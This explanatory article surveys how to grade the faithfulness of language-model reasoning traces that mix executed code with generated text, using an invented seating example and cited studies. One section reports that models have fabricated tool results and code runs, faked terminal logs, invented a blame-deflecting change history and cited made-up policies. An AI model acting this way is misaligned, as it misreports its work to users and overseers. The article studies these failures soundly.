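# Graded faithfulness of reasoning traces that mix executed and free-form steps

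## Mixed reasoning traces and the idea of a degree of faithfulness

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can produce an essay, a computer program or the answer to a question by making that prediction repeatedly. Models do better on problems with several steps if they first write out some working, known as a chain of thought. Users can prompt for this, typically with a few worked examples, or developers can train the model to do it unprompted, as with the reasoning models that companies have released since late 2024.

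Much of that working is arithmetic or logic, which ordinary software does without mistakes, so developers let models call other programs. An interpreter runs code in a language such as Python. A solver takes a formal statement of a problem, such as a set of equations or logical rules, and computes a solution. Both are usually deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. Most of the benefit seems to come from running the code rather than writing it. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that on 40 algorithmic tasks, running the model's code beat reasoning in prose by 31.6 percentage points. When the model wrote code and then worked out the output itself, the gain over prose was 0.15 points.

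The trace is everything the model writes or a program runs between the question and the final answer: free text, program text, tool calls and their results. In an executed step, an interpreter, solver or other deterministic program computes the result. In a generated step, the language model writes the result, which may be prose, a label, a number or program text. In a simulated step, the model writes what a line of code would return, but the line is not run, so the step is generated even though it looks executed. A mixed trace has both executed and generated steps.

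*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a short sample trace in the format of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The task is to find the eigenvalues of a small matrix. The model writes a one-line plan and a few lines of Python, and the interpreter returns 1.38196601 and 3.61803399. The model then correctly rewrites these as (5 ± √5)/2, but wrongly identifies them as the golden ratio, which is about 1.618, and its conjugate. It gives the exact expression as its answer. The interpreter returned only the decimals, so the expression the user receives came from a free-form step.

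### Faithfulness, correctness and plausibility

Process faithfulness is the degree to which a trace shows how the system actually produced the answer. The standard discussion is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which covers explanations of language-processing systems in general. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with one that looks wrong.

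Two rules for testing follow from this. Human judges should not rate an explanation for faithfulness, because they cannot see how the model reached its decision, and if they could, they would not need the explanation. Testers also should not compare the explanation with a correct one written by a human, because the model's mistakes need explaining too, and a faithful explanation of a mistake contains that mistake.

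*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a visibly unfaithful reasoning trace. John has 13 Lego sets, sells them at $15 each, buys 8 video games at $20 each and has $5 left. How many sets does he still have? The correct answer is 2, because he needed $165 and so must have sold 11. The model's trace computes 13 × 15 = 195, then 8 × 20 = 160, then 195 + 5 = 200, and concludes that the answer is 0. The number 0 appears nowhere in the working. It could follow from the trace's opening premise that John sold all 13 sets, but then the three calculations play no part in the answer.

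A correct trace is harder to judge. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains why, using the simplest chain, in which a prompt leads to one intermediate expression and that expression leads to a solution. A model that reasons step by step computes the solution from the intermediate expression alone. In a bypass, the model computes the solution directly from the prompt, without using the expression it has just written. Both processes can produce the same correct chain, so checking that the chain is correct cannot tell them apart.

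Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, use the word differently. They call a system faithful when its computations mirror the textbook definition of logical validity, so an invalid inference would count against it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, separate faithfulness from validity. They call a trace faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and agree with one another and with the conclusion, so a faithful trace can be wrong. This narrower sense of faithfulness suits mixed traces better. When an interpreter correctly runs a mistaken program, the trace shows exactly how the mistaken answer came about, and it would be odd to call that trace unfaithful because of the program's mistake.

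### A model that translates and a solver that computes

Lyu and colleagues proposed Faithful CoT, a two-stage method meant to secure faithfulness by design. In the first stage, called Translation, a language model converts the question into a reasoning chain that interleaves English comments with code in a formal language. In the second, called Problem Solving, a deterministic program runs the code, and its output is the answer. The formal language depends on the task. The method uses Python for arithmetic, Datalog (a language for logical rules) for some questions that combine several facts, and a planning language for household robots.

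Their simplest example asks how many cars are in a parking lot if there are 3 and 2 more arrive. The model writes a numbered list of subquestions as comments. Each comment records whether the subquestion stands alone or depends on earlier ones, and which words of the question support it. The model writes a line of Python under each comment. The first line sets the starting number to 3, the second sets the arrivals to 2, and the last adds them. Python then computes 5. The model never states the answer, so it cannot state one that differs from the code's result.

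A design is faithful by construction in this sense when the answer is the output of running the stated steps. The Lego trace could not occur under such a design. If the code computed 200, the answer would be 200, which would be wrong but would still follow from the steps.

The guarantee is narrower than the name suggests, because it covers the code but not the English comments between the lines of code. Lyu and colleagues did not enforce agreement between the two in their main experiments, so a comment could describe one calculation while the code performed another. The guarantee also does not cover how the model came to write the code. Lyu and colleagues listed this as a limitation, calling the translation stage "still opaque".

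One of the paper's own examples shows a further gap. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, the model first writes in English that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimeter and water a density of 1. It copies both figures into Datalog, and the solver checks whether the first is greater than the second. The solver's comparison is correct, but the hard part of the question is knowing the two densities, and those came from the model's memory. So although the answer is the output of an executed program, the model generated nearly everything of interest in that program.

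The accuracy results are consistent with this. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, as translator, Faithful CoT beat ordinary chain-of-thought on 9 of 10 datasets. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, it scored 72.1% against 63.1%. When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and had the model predict the answer from its own chain, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points. Faithful CoT lost only on StrategyQA, where it scored 63.0% against 73.2%. Lyu and colleagues mostly blamed Codex's unfamiliarity with Datalog, since 29% of the errors they examined there were syntax errors, but a stronger translator did not close the gap. In the group's later post on DebugML, GPT-4 raised the GSM8K score to 95.0%, while the StrategyQA score fell to 54.0%. Execution helps with what an interpreter can compute, but the difficulty in StrategyQA, as in the question about the pear, often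 lies in finding the right facts.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict fails

Three years before Faithful CoT, Jacovi and Goldberg warned against taking such guarantees on trust. They argued that a claim that a system is interpretable by design needs the same tests as an explanation added afterwards. Their larger complaint was that researchers treated faithfulness as a property that a method either has or lacks, and then looked for a counterexample, which they nearly always found.

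Jacovi and Goldberg argued that every explanation method will eventually fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness. An explanation in human terms approximates what the model does and loses information, so for some inputs it must differ from the actual process. A single such input is enough to fail the test, and the failure doesn't help a user decide whether to rely on a particular explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that the field should grade faithfulness on a scale, with the aim of being able to say when a method is faithful enough for a given use. They sketched two ways to do this. One grades by model and task, since a method might be faithful for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. The other grades by region of the input space, down to single inputs, so that a user could trust some explanations from a method that is unreliable overall. They gave no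 formula and left finding one as a challenge to others.

The argument about lost information does not apply to the executed steps in a mixed trace, because they do not approximate anything. The line of code that adds 3 and 2 is the computation that produced the 5, so that step can simply be called faithful. The generated steps around it have no such guarantee. Steps within one trace therefore differ in whether their faithfulness is guaranteed, and neither of Jacovi and Goldberg's two scales measures that difference. A single verdict on the whole trace will be wrong about part of it. Calling the trace "faithful" extends the interpreter's guarantee to a generated step, such as the one giving the density of a pear, while calling it "unfaithful" wrongly includes a comparison that ran exactly as shown.

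Others have since also called for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Nwadike and colleagues argue that imperfect faithfulness is no reason to discard traces as evidence, and that researchers should measure faithfulness, compare it between systems and try to improve it. They include programs and tool-call logs among the traces worth examining, since an evaluator can run the programs and replay the logs.

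Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, went as far as a formula, though for traces of text alone. A capable language model first reads the trace and marks, for each step, which earlier steps are needed to justify it. Liu and colleagues then measure how strongly the model under test depends on the earlier steps when it predicts each new one, and divide that dependence into two amounts. D₂ is the part that the marked supporting steps account for, and D₁ is the remainder, which comes from elsewhere in the preceding text. The unfaithfulness of the trace is

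D₁ / (D₁ + D₂),

a fraction between 0 and 1. For Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, it averaged about 0.18 on a set of competition mathematics problems and 0.26 on questions that chain several facts together.

In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues compared the scores of right and wrong answers using Cliff's δ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when wrong answers tend to have higher (less faithful) scores. For Qwen3-30B, δ was 0.19 and 0.15 on two mathematics sets and −0.18 on the fact-chaining questions. Wrong answers therefore had slightly less faithful traces in mathematics and slightly more faithful ones on the fact-chaining questions, so accuracy is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. The score depends on another model's judgment of which steps support which, and it does not account for steps that an interpreter ran.

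### The seating question

A small invented case makes the problem concrete:

*Members come from Mumbai, Delhi, London, Dover, Baltimore and Washington. Each country gets one table of 8 seats, 2 of them reserved for staff. How many seats are open to members?*

The model writes a short program that counts the distinct countries, subtracts the staff seats from the seats at a table, and multiplies the two results. The program needs a country for each city, which the question does not give and Python cannot compute, so the model supplies six labels. The interpreter performs the three operations, and the model restates the result in a final sentence. The trace has 11 steps, of which 3 are executed and 8 are generated.

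| Step | Content | Kind | Uses the results of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program text | Generated | No earlier step |
| 2 | Mumbai: India | Generated | No earlier step |
| 3 | Delhi: India | Generated | No earlier step |
| 4 | London: United Kingdom | Generated | No earlier step |
| 5 | Dover: United Kingdom | Generated | No earlier step |
| 6 | Baltimore: United States | Generated | No earlier step |
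| 7 | Washington: United States | Generated | No earlier step |
| 8 | Number of distinct countries = 3 | Executed | Steps 1 to 7 |
| 9 | 8 − 2 = 6 | Executed | Step 1 |
| 10 | 3 × 6 = 18 | Executed | Steps 1, 8 and 9 |
| 11 | "18 seats are open to members." | Generated | Step 10 |

The last column describes a dependency graph, which has a node for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result. Each of the six labels has an arrow to the count of countries. The program text has an arrow to each of the three operations, because the interpreter runs its lines and because it supplies the numbers 8 and 2 for the subtraction. The count and the subtraction both have arrows to the multiplication, which has an arrow to the closing sentence. The program text and the labels have no incoming arrows, because the model produces them from the question and what it learned in training.

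Creswell and Shanahan drew diagrams like this to compare systems and to show where an answer could draw on the question directly. In their own system, one language model selects statements from a given text and another draws an inference from them without seeing the question, which stops it from guessing the answer and working backwards. They call a trace connected if every statement that a step uses comes from the given text or an earlier step. A connected trace is valid if each inference also follows logically from the statements it uses. The seating trace is connected but not valid by this standard, because nothing in the question implies that Dover is in the United Kingdom. There is another Dover in Delaware, within a hundred miles of both Baltimore and Washington.

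### What a grade would have to measure

Anyone who wants to put a number on this trace has to decide what it should measure. One natural measure is the share of the trace that was executed, which is 3 of 11 steps. Counting arrows instead would give a different figure, so the unit always needs to be stated. Either way, the share describes the layout of the trace, and an analyst can calculate it from a complete log without access to the model's internals.

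The answer causally relies on a step if changing the step's result while holding the question fixed changes the answer. The layout alone cannot establish this. In the seating trace, the arrow from the multiplication to the closing sentence shows that the sentence restates the interpreter's 18, but it does not prove that the model would have written something else had the interpreter returned 24. This uncertainty arises wherever the model writes the final answer, as it did with the eigenvalues, but not in Faithful CoT, where the solver's output is the answer.

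*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) found that models can write sound executable steps and then state an answer from memory. It trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters to write each solution as a graph of operations that a program could execute. For one set of tests, the models also stated their own answer after the graph. One dataset changed the meaning of the arithmetic signs in GSM8K problems and gave the new definitions in the prompt, so an answer remembered from the original problem would be wrong. Executing Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result 44.29% of the time, but its stated answers were right only 0.20% of the time, and 42.0% of them matched the answers to the original problems. On two other sets of mathematics problems, the accuracy of the graphs and that of the stated answers differed by less than half a percentage point after training,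 so models do not always do this. A count of executable steps would not have detected it where it occurred.

A grade must also reflect translation fidelity, which is whether the program means what the question means. Suppose the model had written a program that counted cities instead of countries. The interpreter would have returned 6 × 6 = 36, every operation would have run as shown, and the answer would have relied on all of them. Such errors are common enough to matter. In a sample of 100 wrong answers on GSM8K, Lyu and colleagues traced 49 to a subquestion that the model had framed wrongly. *Logic-LM* (2023), which pairs a language model with logic solvers much as Faithful CoT does, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition conflates faithfulness with translation fidelity. The solver's work is faithful to the formulation even if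 the formulation is wrong. In the cities example, the trace would fully explain why the program returned 36, but running the program could not show whether the question asked for the number of cities.

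## Executed, simulated and generated steps

Measuring the faithfulness of a mixed trace requires first labeling each step by what computed its result. A step's appearance is a poor guide, because a model can write text that looks exactly like a program's output.

In the seating trace, Python computes 8 − 2 = 6, so that step is executed. If the model had written the same line of Python and then typed the 6 itself without running the code, the step would be simulated and therefore generated, even though the 6 would still be correct.

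Program text counts as generated even if it later runs. The model wrote the subtraction, and Python supplied only the 6. Comments are also generated, and the interpreter skips them. In the seating trace, any comments would belong to step 1, the program text. A comment reading "three countries" would match the interpreter's count, but no program would have produced or tested the comment.

A program that calls a model is harder to classify. Suppose the seating program contained a function that sent each city's name to a language model and returned the country the model named. Python would run the function and log a successful call, but a model would still have written "United Kingdom" for Dover. It makes sense to treat the returned label as a generated step and whatever Python then does with it as executed. Otherwise a developer could turn all six labels into executed steps by moving them inside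 a function, without changing how the system arrived at them. Fixing the model's settings so that it always gives the same reply would not make the label an executed step either, because the trace still wouldn't show how the model got from "Dover" to "United Kingdom".

Conversely, an explanation can read like a model's prose but come from a program. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a system for mathematics problems in which the model mostly transcribes the question. One problem asks in how many ways 7 people can sit around a table if no two of a certain three are adjacent. The model contributes only "n=7 k=3". A program seats the other four people in 6 ways, places the three in the gaps in 24 ways, and multiplies to get 144. It records each step as it goes, and a second program, with no access to the problem, turns the record into sentences. Those sentences are executed steps, because a deterministic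 program wrote them, while the two transcribed numbers are generated. This design limits coverage, since the system relies on 5,741 problem templates and gives no answer when it cannot derive a result. It answered 95.6% of a standard set of 5,000 problems correctly, but Bruno had built templates from those same problems, so the score does not predict performance on new ones.

### How Chain of Code mixes execution and simulation

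The best-known method that deliberately mixes executed and simulated lines comes from Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*. Their opening example resembles the seating question: it lists places such as Mumbai, London and Washington and asks how many countries the speaker has visited. Python can count countries but has no built-in way to find the country for a city. Chain of Code therefore lets the model write a program that calls a function such as `get_country`, which nobody has defined, and deals with the problem when it arises:

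1. Python tries to run the next line of the program. If the line works, Python updates the program state, which is the list of variables and their current values.
2. If the line raises an error, a language model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the program state. It then writes the new state.
3. Python takes over that state and tries the following line. This also works inside loops and if-statements.
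4. When the program ends, the system returns the value of the variable named `answer`.

A three-line program shows how execution passes from Python to the model and back. Python runs the first line, which sets `answer` to 0. The second line adds the result of `is_sarcastic('you don't say')` to `answer`. Python can't run this line because the function doesn't exist, so the model writes the new state, in which `answer` is 1. Python then runs the third line, which adds 1, and gets 2.

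On the second line, the model judged the remark and wrote the new value of `answer`, so it also did the addition, which Python could have done. The whole line is therefore simulated. If the function had only sent the remark to a model and returned 1, the judgment would be generated and the addition executed.

An analyst needs a log of what happened to each line, because the program text alone does not show which lines Python ran. Any error passes a line to the model, so a misspelled variable name has the same effect as an undefined function. The same program could also run entirely in Python on one question and partly in the model on another.

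In another of the paper's examples, the question is how many fruits there are among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The model classifies each item as a fruit or not, Python adds up the quantities, and the answer is 7. A botanist would count the pepper and get 8. The addition would be correct in both cases, and the answers differ only because of a simulated step, the classification of the pepper.

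### The 2023 ablation

Li and colleagues based their case for mixing on an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because language models did poorly on them. The main model was text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, which was given three worked examples from each task. The table gives average scores in percent.

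| Method | All tasks | Algorithmic tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and model interleaved line by line | 84 | 95 | 74 |
| Python runs the whole program; if it fails, the model simulates it and writes the states | 82 | 95 | 70 |
| Python alone | 48 | 80 | 18 |
| Model simulates every line and writes the states | 63 | 58 | 68 |
| Model simulates the program and writes only the answer | 57 | 50 | 63 |
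| Chain-of-thought | 72 | 71 | 74 |
| Direct answer | 55 | 41 | 67 |

Python alone scored zero on 11 of the 23 tasks because the programs called functions that did not exist. Simulation alone failed on tasks suited to Python, such as multi-step arithmetic, where the model scored 0% when it simulated every line and 100% when Python ran the code. Interleaving the two beat either one alone, and it beat chain-of-thought by 12 points. The gain over chain-of-thought came from the algorithmic tasks, since the two methods tied at 74% on the language tasks.

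The ablation gives weaker support to mixing within a single program. Interleaving scored only 2 points more than the simpler method that tries to run the whole program in Python and, if that fails, leaves all of it to the model. The gap comes from one task, and the two methods have the same average over the other 22. The task is to choose which of two phrases puts its adjectives in the normal English order, as in "small square grey Japanese cloth shoe". The model has to recognize "grey" as a color and "cloth" as a material, and Python can then compare their positions. Interleaving scored 98% on this task and the simpler method 62%.

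Li and colleagues accept that the simpler method is a reasonable alternative on this benchmark, but they expect it to fail where a program needs both code and a model. They give the example of a robot sorting rubbish, where code has to operate the camera and arm, a model has to judge what is compostable, and each depends on the other's results along the way.

### What later tests found about simulation

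The gap narrowed with GPT-4, a better model. Li and colleagues measured 91% for Chain of Code and 88% for chain-of-thought. Stronger models benefited less from the interpreter on these tasks, but that does not mean simulation can replace execution in general.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, compared executed and simulated steps more directly. They had models write a formal plan for each problem, using a Python program for mathematics and a set of logical statements for logic. In one condition the model stated the answer straight after the plan, in another it worked through the plan step by step, and in a third a real interpreter or solver ran a plan of the same kind. Working through the plan usually beat answering at once, but the real solver did best in most combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers marked the answer wrong, or guessed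 at random on multiple-choice questions, when the solver could not read a plan.

Reasoning models are much better at simulation. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet to predict the output of 427 short Python programs on 12 inputs each. The inputs included ordinary values, extreme ones such as empty strings, and invalid ones that should cause an error. Accuracy ranged from roughly 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input.

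Nearly half of the models' failures on valid inputs were computation errors, such as Gemini working out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9. Gemini also counted a list of 100 items as 96. On another program, it traced every operation correctly to the string "aaayyyaba" and then reported "aaayyyaab". Claude got the wrong value for an MD5 hash, a digital fingerprint that Python computes in one line but that is very laborious to work out by hand. In a follow-up test, Abdollahi and colleagues gave the models a tool, which corrected 58% of the computation errors.

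These programs averaged about 8 to 12 lines, so the accuracy may not carry over to longer ones. In Tong and colleagues' tests on algorithmic tasks, simulated code was hardly better than prose. High accuracy, though, makes it harder to label steps as executed or simulated, because an output that matches the true one could have come from running the code or from the model. When models' invented outputs were usually wrong, a reader could often catch them by running the code.

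All of this concerns code that has a correct output. Nobody has written the code for a function like `is_sarcastic`, so running the program cannot produce a correct output to judge the model's simulation against.

### Why checking a step is not executing it

A program can also check reasoning that a model has already written, as in *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026). A model first answers the question in prose. A second model call receives only the question and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. This call doesn't include the answer, so the model can't leave out a constraint just because the answer violates it. A third call converts the prose into a sequence of typed steps.

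The type of a step determines whether a program or a language model checks it. A COMPUTE step contains an expression and the value the model gave for it. A program evaluates the expression and compares the result with the model's value. An ASSUME step takes a premise from the context of the question. A DEDUCE step draws an inference, usually by a named rule such as transitivity (if x = y and y = z, then x = z). A CONCLUDE step gives the final answer. A language model audits these last three types.

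If the model had answered the seating question in prose and written "8 − 2 = 6", VeryTrace would turn this into a COMPUTE step, evaluate 8 − 2 and approve the 6. The model's step would still be generated, because the 6 used in the rest of the reasoning came from the model. The check is a separate, executed step, and its result is that the two values agree. Removing the check would leave the 6 and everything that followed from it in place, whereas the original seating trace would have no 6 without the interpreter.

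A failed check has more influence because it can change the final answer. VeryTrace sends the model a report of the error and asks for a new solution, up to five times, but the model still writes the replacement value.

A passed check is also weak evidence of process faithfulness, because it establishes only that the value is correct. If the model had reproduced the 6 from a similar problem without subtracting anything, the check would still have passed.

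Approval of the other types of step is weaker still. A model would have to judge the claim that Dover is in the United Kingdom, so its approval would add a second generated step that agreed with the first. How often a model does the checking depends heavily on the subject, and so does the meaning of "Verified by VeryTrace". A program performed 80.7% of the checks on calculations in problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but 2.8% in CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships.

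The program's checks seem to help. When Zhong and colleagues replaced them with model audits, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME, a difference of two of the 30 problems, and from 82% to 77% on the longest planning tasks. On a separate benchmark of grade-school mathematics, the complete verifier wrongly accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones.

### The roles of executed code

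Code that is actually executed can also contribute very little to an answer. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies how AI agents behave on everyday tasks such as planning a trip. One of its 23 categories of behavior covers five roles that executed code can play, and the table applies them to the seating question.

| Role | What the code does | Possible case in the seating question |
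|---|---|---|
| Primary calculation | Produces results used in the answer | Python multiplies 3 by 6 |
| Verification | Checks something produced by another route | The model finds 18 in prose, then runs 3 × 6 to check |
| Artifact generation | Creates the product the user asked for | Python draws a seating plan |
| Environment inspection | Explores files, software or settings | Python looks for a membership list |
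| Text rendering or placeholder | Prints supplied words or values | Python prints "18 seats", which the model typed into the program |

The last role fits the definition awkwardly. The step is executed because Python produces the output "18 seats", but the model wrote every character of it. A program that prints an answer the model has already found in prose therefore adds an executed step without any executed calculation. In the original seating trace, all three executed steps are primary calculation.

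Song and colleagues label each interaction with only the role most central to the result, ignoring incidental printing if the code did something more substantial. That is reasonable for comparing agents but too coarse for a single trace, where one call may calculate a total and the next may only print it. The labels also involve judgment. Three human annotators agreed unanimously on 47.3% of labels across all 23 categories. The judge model Song and colleagues chose matched the human majority in 83.5% of the cases that had one.

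How much code an agent runs depends partly on the model. Across 18 models and 86 tasks, GPT and Gemma models often finished without running any code, while Claude and Qwen models often ran code both before and after their first substantial answer.

### Claims to have run code that never ran

Song and colleagues do not count code that an agent writes but never runs. They use the label "claimed not shown" when an agent says it checked its result but shows no check. Both rules guard against the known problem of models sometimes reporting executions that did not happen.

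*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) identified four logged conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code. Some users challenged such fabrications, but others did not. More often, the model evaluated a short piece of code with no indication of how. Such an answer may well be correct and contains no false claim of execution, but the user cannot tell whether a program produced it.

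Agents that work on software can do more damage this way. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counted 86 incidents in which a coding agent claimed an action or investigation with nothing to support it. In one, the agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorized configuration change. Another 53 incidents involved fabricated evidence, such as fake terminal logs. After causing a crash, one agent invented a history of code changes that deflected the blame. These counts cover only known incidents, so they don't show how often agents do this.

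*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, the agent reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of traces. Much of the cause lay in the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. Instead of waiting for a tool's result, some models wrote the tool request and a final answer in the same reply. The harness gave priority to the answer and ended the task, so the requested call never ran and the values in the answer were invented. A harness that stopped the model after each request would prevent this particular failure, so the rates depend on the harness as well as the model.

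People can also miss invented tool results. Gurram had three annotators judge 100 traces, using reference texts that described each task without giving the correct values. In eight of the traces where the majority of annotators disagreed with an automatic validator, they had accepted a plausible result that the agent described without running any tool.

Even a log that shows a real call does not prove that the value in the trace came from it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) forced models to call a tool that always returned something unusable. The models responded dishonestly 14.10% of the time, either asserting a value that the tool's reply could not support or declining to answer and citing an invented policy or limitation. There were no dishonest responses when the tool reported an error, but the rate rose as high as 45.3% when it reported "ok"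 and returned data that was, for example, empty, outdated or corrupted. In those cases, an analyst who looked only for a successful call would have labeled an invented value as executed.

The label therefore has to come from comparing the value in the trace with the value the tool returned, as recorded in the harness's log. Gurram's validator makes this comparison for temperatures, prices, dates and other specific values in an agent's answer. Most of the simulated tools always gave the same result for the same request, so Gurram could also rerun the logged calls. All 10,396 results matched, apart from dates that depended on when the call ran. The calendar was an exception, since several sessions changed it at once. Repeating a call to a tool like that, or to a live web search, may give a different result, so the original log is the only record of what the tool returned.

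## Counting executed and generated dependencies

Once an analyst has labeled the steps of a trace, the simplest thing to measure is its executed share, the fraction that a program computed. The unit can be steps, dependencies or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes):

- By steps: executed steps / all steps
- By dependencies: dependencies that end in an executed step / all dependencies
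- By tokens: tokens in the results of executed steps / all tokens in the trace

These formulas for mixed traces are new, and the closest published ratios count something different. The counts leave out the question because it is not part of the trace. A dependency counts as executed when the step that uses the earlier result is executed, because a program then determines what happens to that result. For example, the arrow from the Dover label to the country count is an executed dependency, even though a model wrote the label.

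### The 18 dependencies in the seating trace

The executed share of the seating trace is 3 of 11 steps, or 27%. Before counting dependencies, the analyst must decide what an arrow represents. The dependency graph so far has 12 arrows, each showing that a step uses an earlier step's result. But the program text also affects the labels. The model named a country for each city because the program needed one, and a program that counted cities would have needed no labels.

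Ordinary code contains influences of this kind too. Weiser's *Program Slicing* (1981) describes a program that reads X, then sets Z to 1 if X is below 1 and to 2 otherwise. The line that tests X changes no variable, but it affects Z. For the same reason, an arrow should run from the program text to each label, which brings the total to 18.

| From | To | Arrows | Arrows ending in an executed step |
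|---|---|---|---|
| Program text | Each of the six labels | 6 | 0 |
| Each of the six labels | Country count | 6 | 6 |
| Program text | Country count, subtraction and multiplication | 3 | 3 |
| Country count and subtraction | Multiplication | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplication | Closing sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 11 |

The executed share of dependencies is therefore 11 of 18, or 61%. With the original 12 arrows, it would be 11 of 12, or 92%, for the same trace. The larger graph is more informative because the smaller one has only one arrow that ends in a generated step.

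The share by dependencies is more than twice the share by steps, mainly because the country count receives seven arrows. One operation with many inputs can account for most of the share by dependencies. If the question had listed 20 cities, Python would still have performed three operations, but the share by steps would have fallen to 3 of 25 (12%) and the share by dependencies to 25 of 46 (54%).

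Tokens are the least useful unit because the token share mostly measures how much text the tools return. The interpreter's results (3, 6 and 18) take only a few tokens, while even a short program takes a few dozen. If the program prints only the 18, the other two results never appear as text. A tool that returned a long web page would instead push the share close to 100%, even if the model used one sentence of the page.

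### Changing the count without changing the computation

An analyst can also change the share by dividing the same work differently. The table gives the share for the seating trace and five variations on it.

| Version of the trace | Executed steps | Executed dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 3 of 11 (27%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Subtraction and multiplication merged | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
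| Six labels merged into one step | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Unused executed line added | 4 of 12 (33%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Multiplication by 1 added | 4 of 12 (33%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Cities counted instead of countries | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Merging the subtraction and the multiplication gives one line that multiplies the number of countries by (8 − 2). Python does the same arithmetic and still returns 18, but the trace loses one executed step and two arrows. One of those arrows connected the two operations, and the other ran from the program text to one of them.

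A fixed rule, such as one step per arithmetic operation, would prevent this change. It would not determine how to divide all code into steps, because a single Python command can count the distinct countries, but the interpreter makes many comparisons to run it.

Free text has no grammar of operations that divides it into steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cuts traces at words such as "Therefore" and "However" and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. The six labels in the seating trace each have fewer than 30 characters. If a similar rule merged them into one step, the executed share by steps would rise from 27% to 50% with no additional execution.

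Unused lines cause a different problem. If the program also computed 2 + 2 and did nothing with the result, the executed share would rise with either unit of counting, and a developer could raise it further by adding more such lines.

### Backward slicing

Backward slicing removes unused lines. It starts at the answer, follows the arrows backward and keeps only the steps it reaches. Nothing uses the result of 2 + 2, so no arrow leads from it to the closing sentence, and slicing removes it. The counts then return to 3 of 11 and 11 of 18.

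Weiser developed slicing for debugging. A programmer picks a line and one or more variables, and the slicer deletes statements that cannot affect those variables' values at that line. The remaining program must give the same values there whenever the original program finishes. Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest such program, because it would have to decide whether any two pieces of code do the same thing. Practical slicers instead follow the flow of data, so they keep each statement that sets a relevant variable, even if the variable's value doesn't change.

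Slicing can therefore leave padding in place. If the program multiplied the 18 by 1 before returning it, a slicer would keep the extra operation because it lies between the real multiplication and the closing sentence, and the share by steps would stay at 4 of 12. Slicing also doesn't correct for merged operations. In the version with the subtraction and multiplication on one line, all 10 steps lead to the answer, so the share remains 2 of 10.

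A slicer can read a line of code to see which variables it uses, but a generated step comes from a call to a language model, which contains no readable rule connecting its inputs to its output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slicer must then keep everything that went into the prompt. The model had all ten earlier steps in its context when it wrote the closing sentence of the seating trace, and it had the program text and the earlier labels when it wrote each label. A graph with an arrow for each of these possible influences has 42 arrows. Only 11 end in an executed step, so the share drops to 26%.

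Xu and colleagues narrow the possibilities by comparing inputs with outputs. They sorted 8,119 pairs from real programs into 25 categories according to how much of the input reappeared and in what form. An input might be copied word for word, reduced to a score, or leave no trace. When a slicer dropped the inputs that left no trace, it removed an average of 23% of the code lines in files that had such inputs, and a manual check found no lost dependencies. The method can show that content reappeared but not where the model got it. If the model had worked out the seating answer itself, its "18" would still look like a copy of the interpreter's.

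### Published ratios

Liu and colleagues apply something close to backward slicing to free text. In addition to computing an unfaithfulness score, they separate steps that have a path to the answer from "off-path" steps that don't. Their inefficiency score is the fraction of the model's total measured dependence on earlier steps that occurs in off-path steps, so each step counts in proportion to that dependence, not its length.

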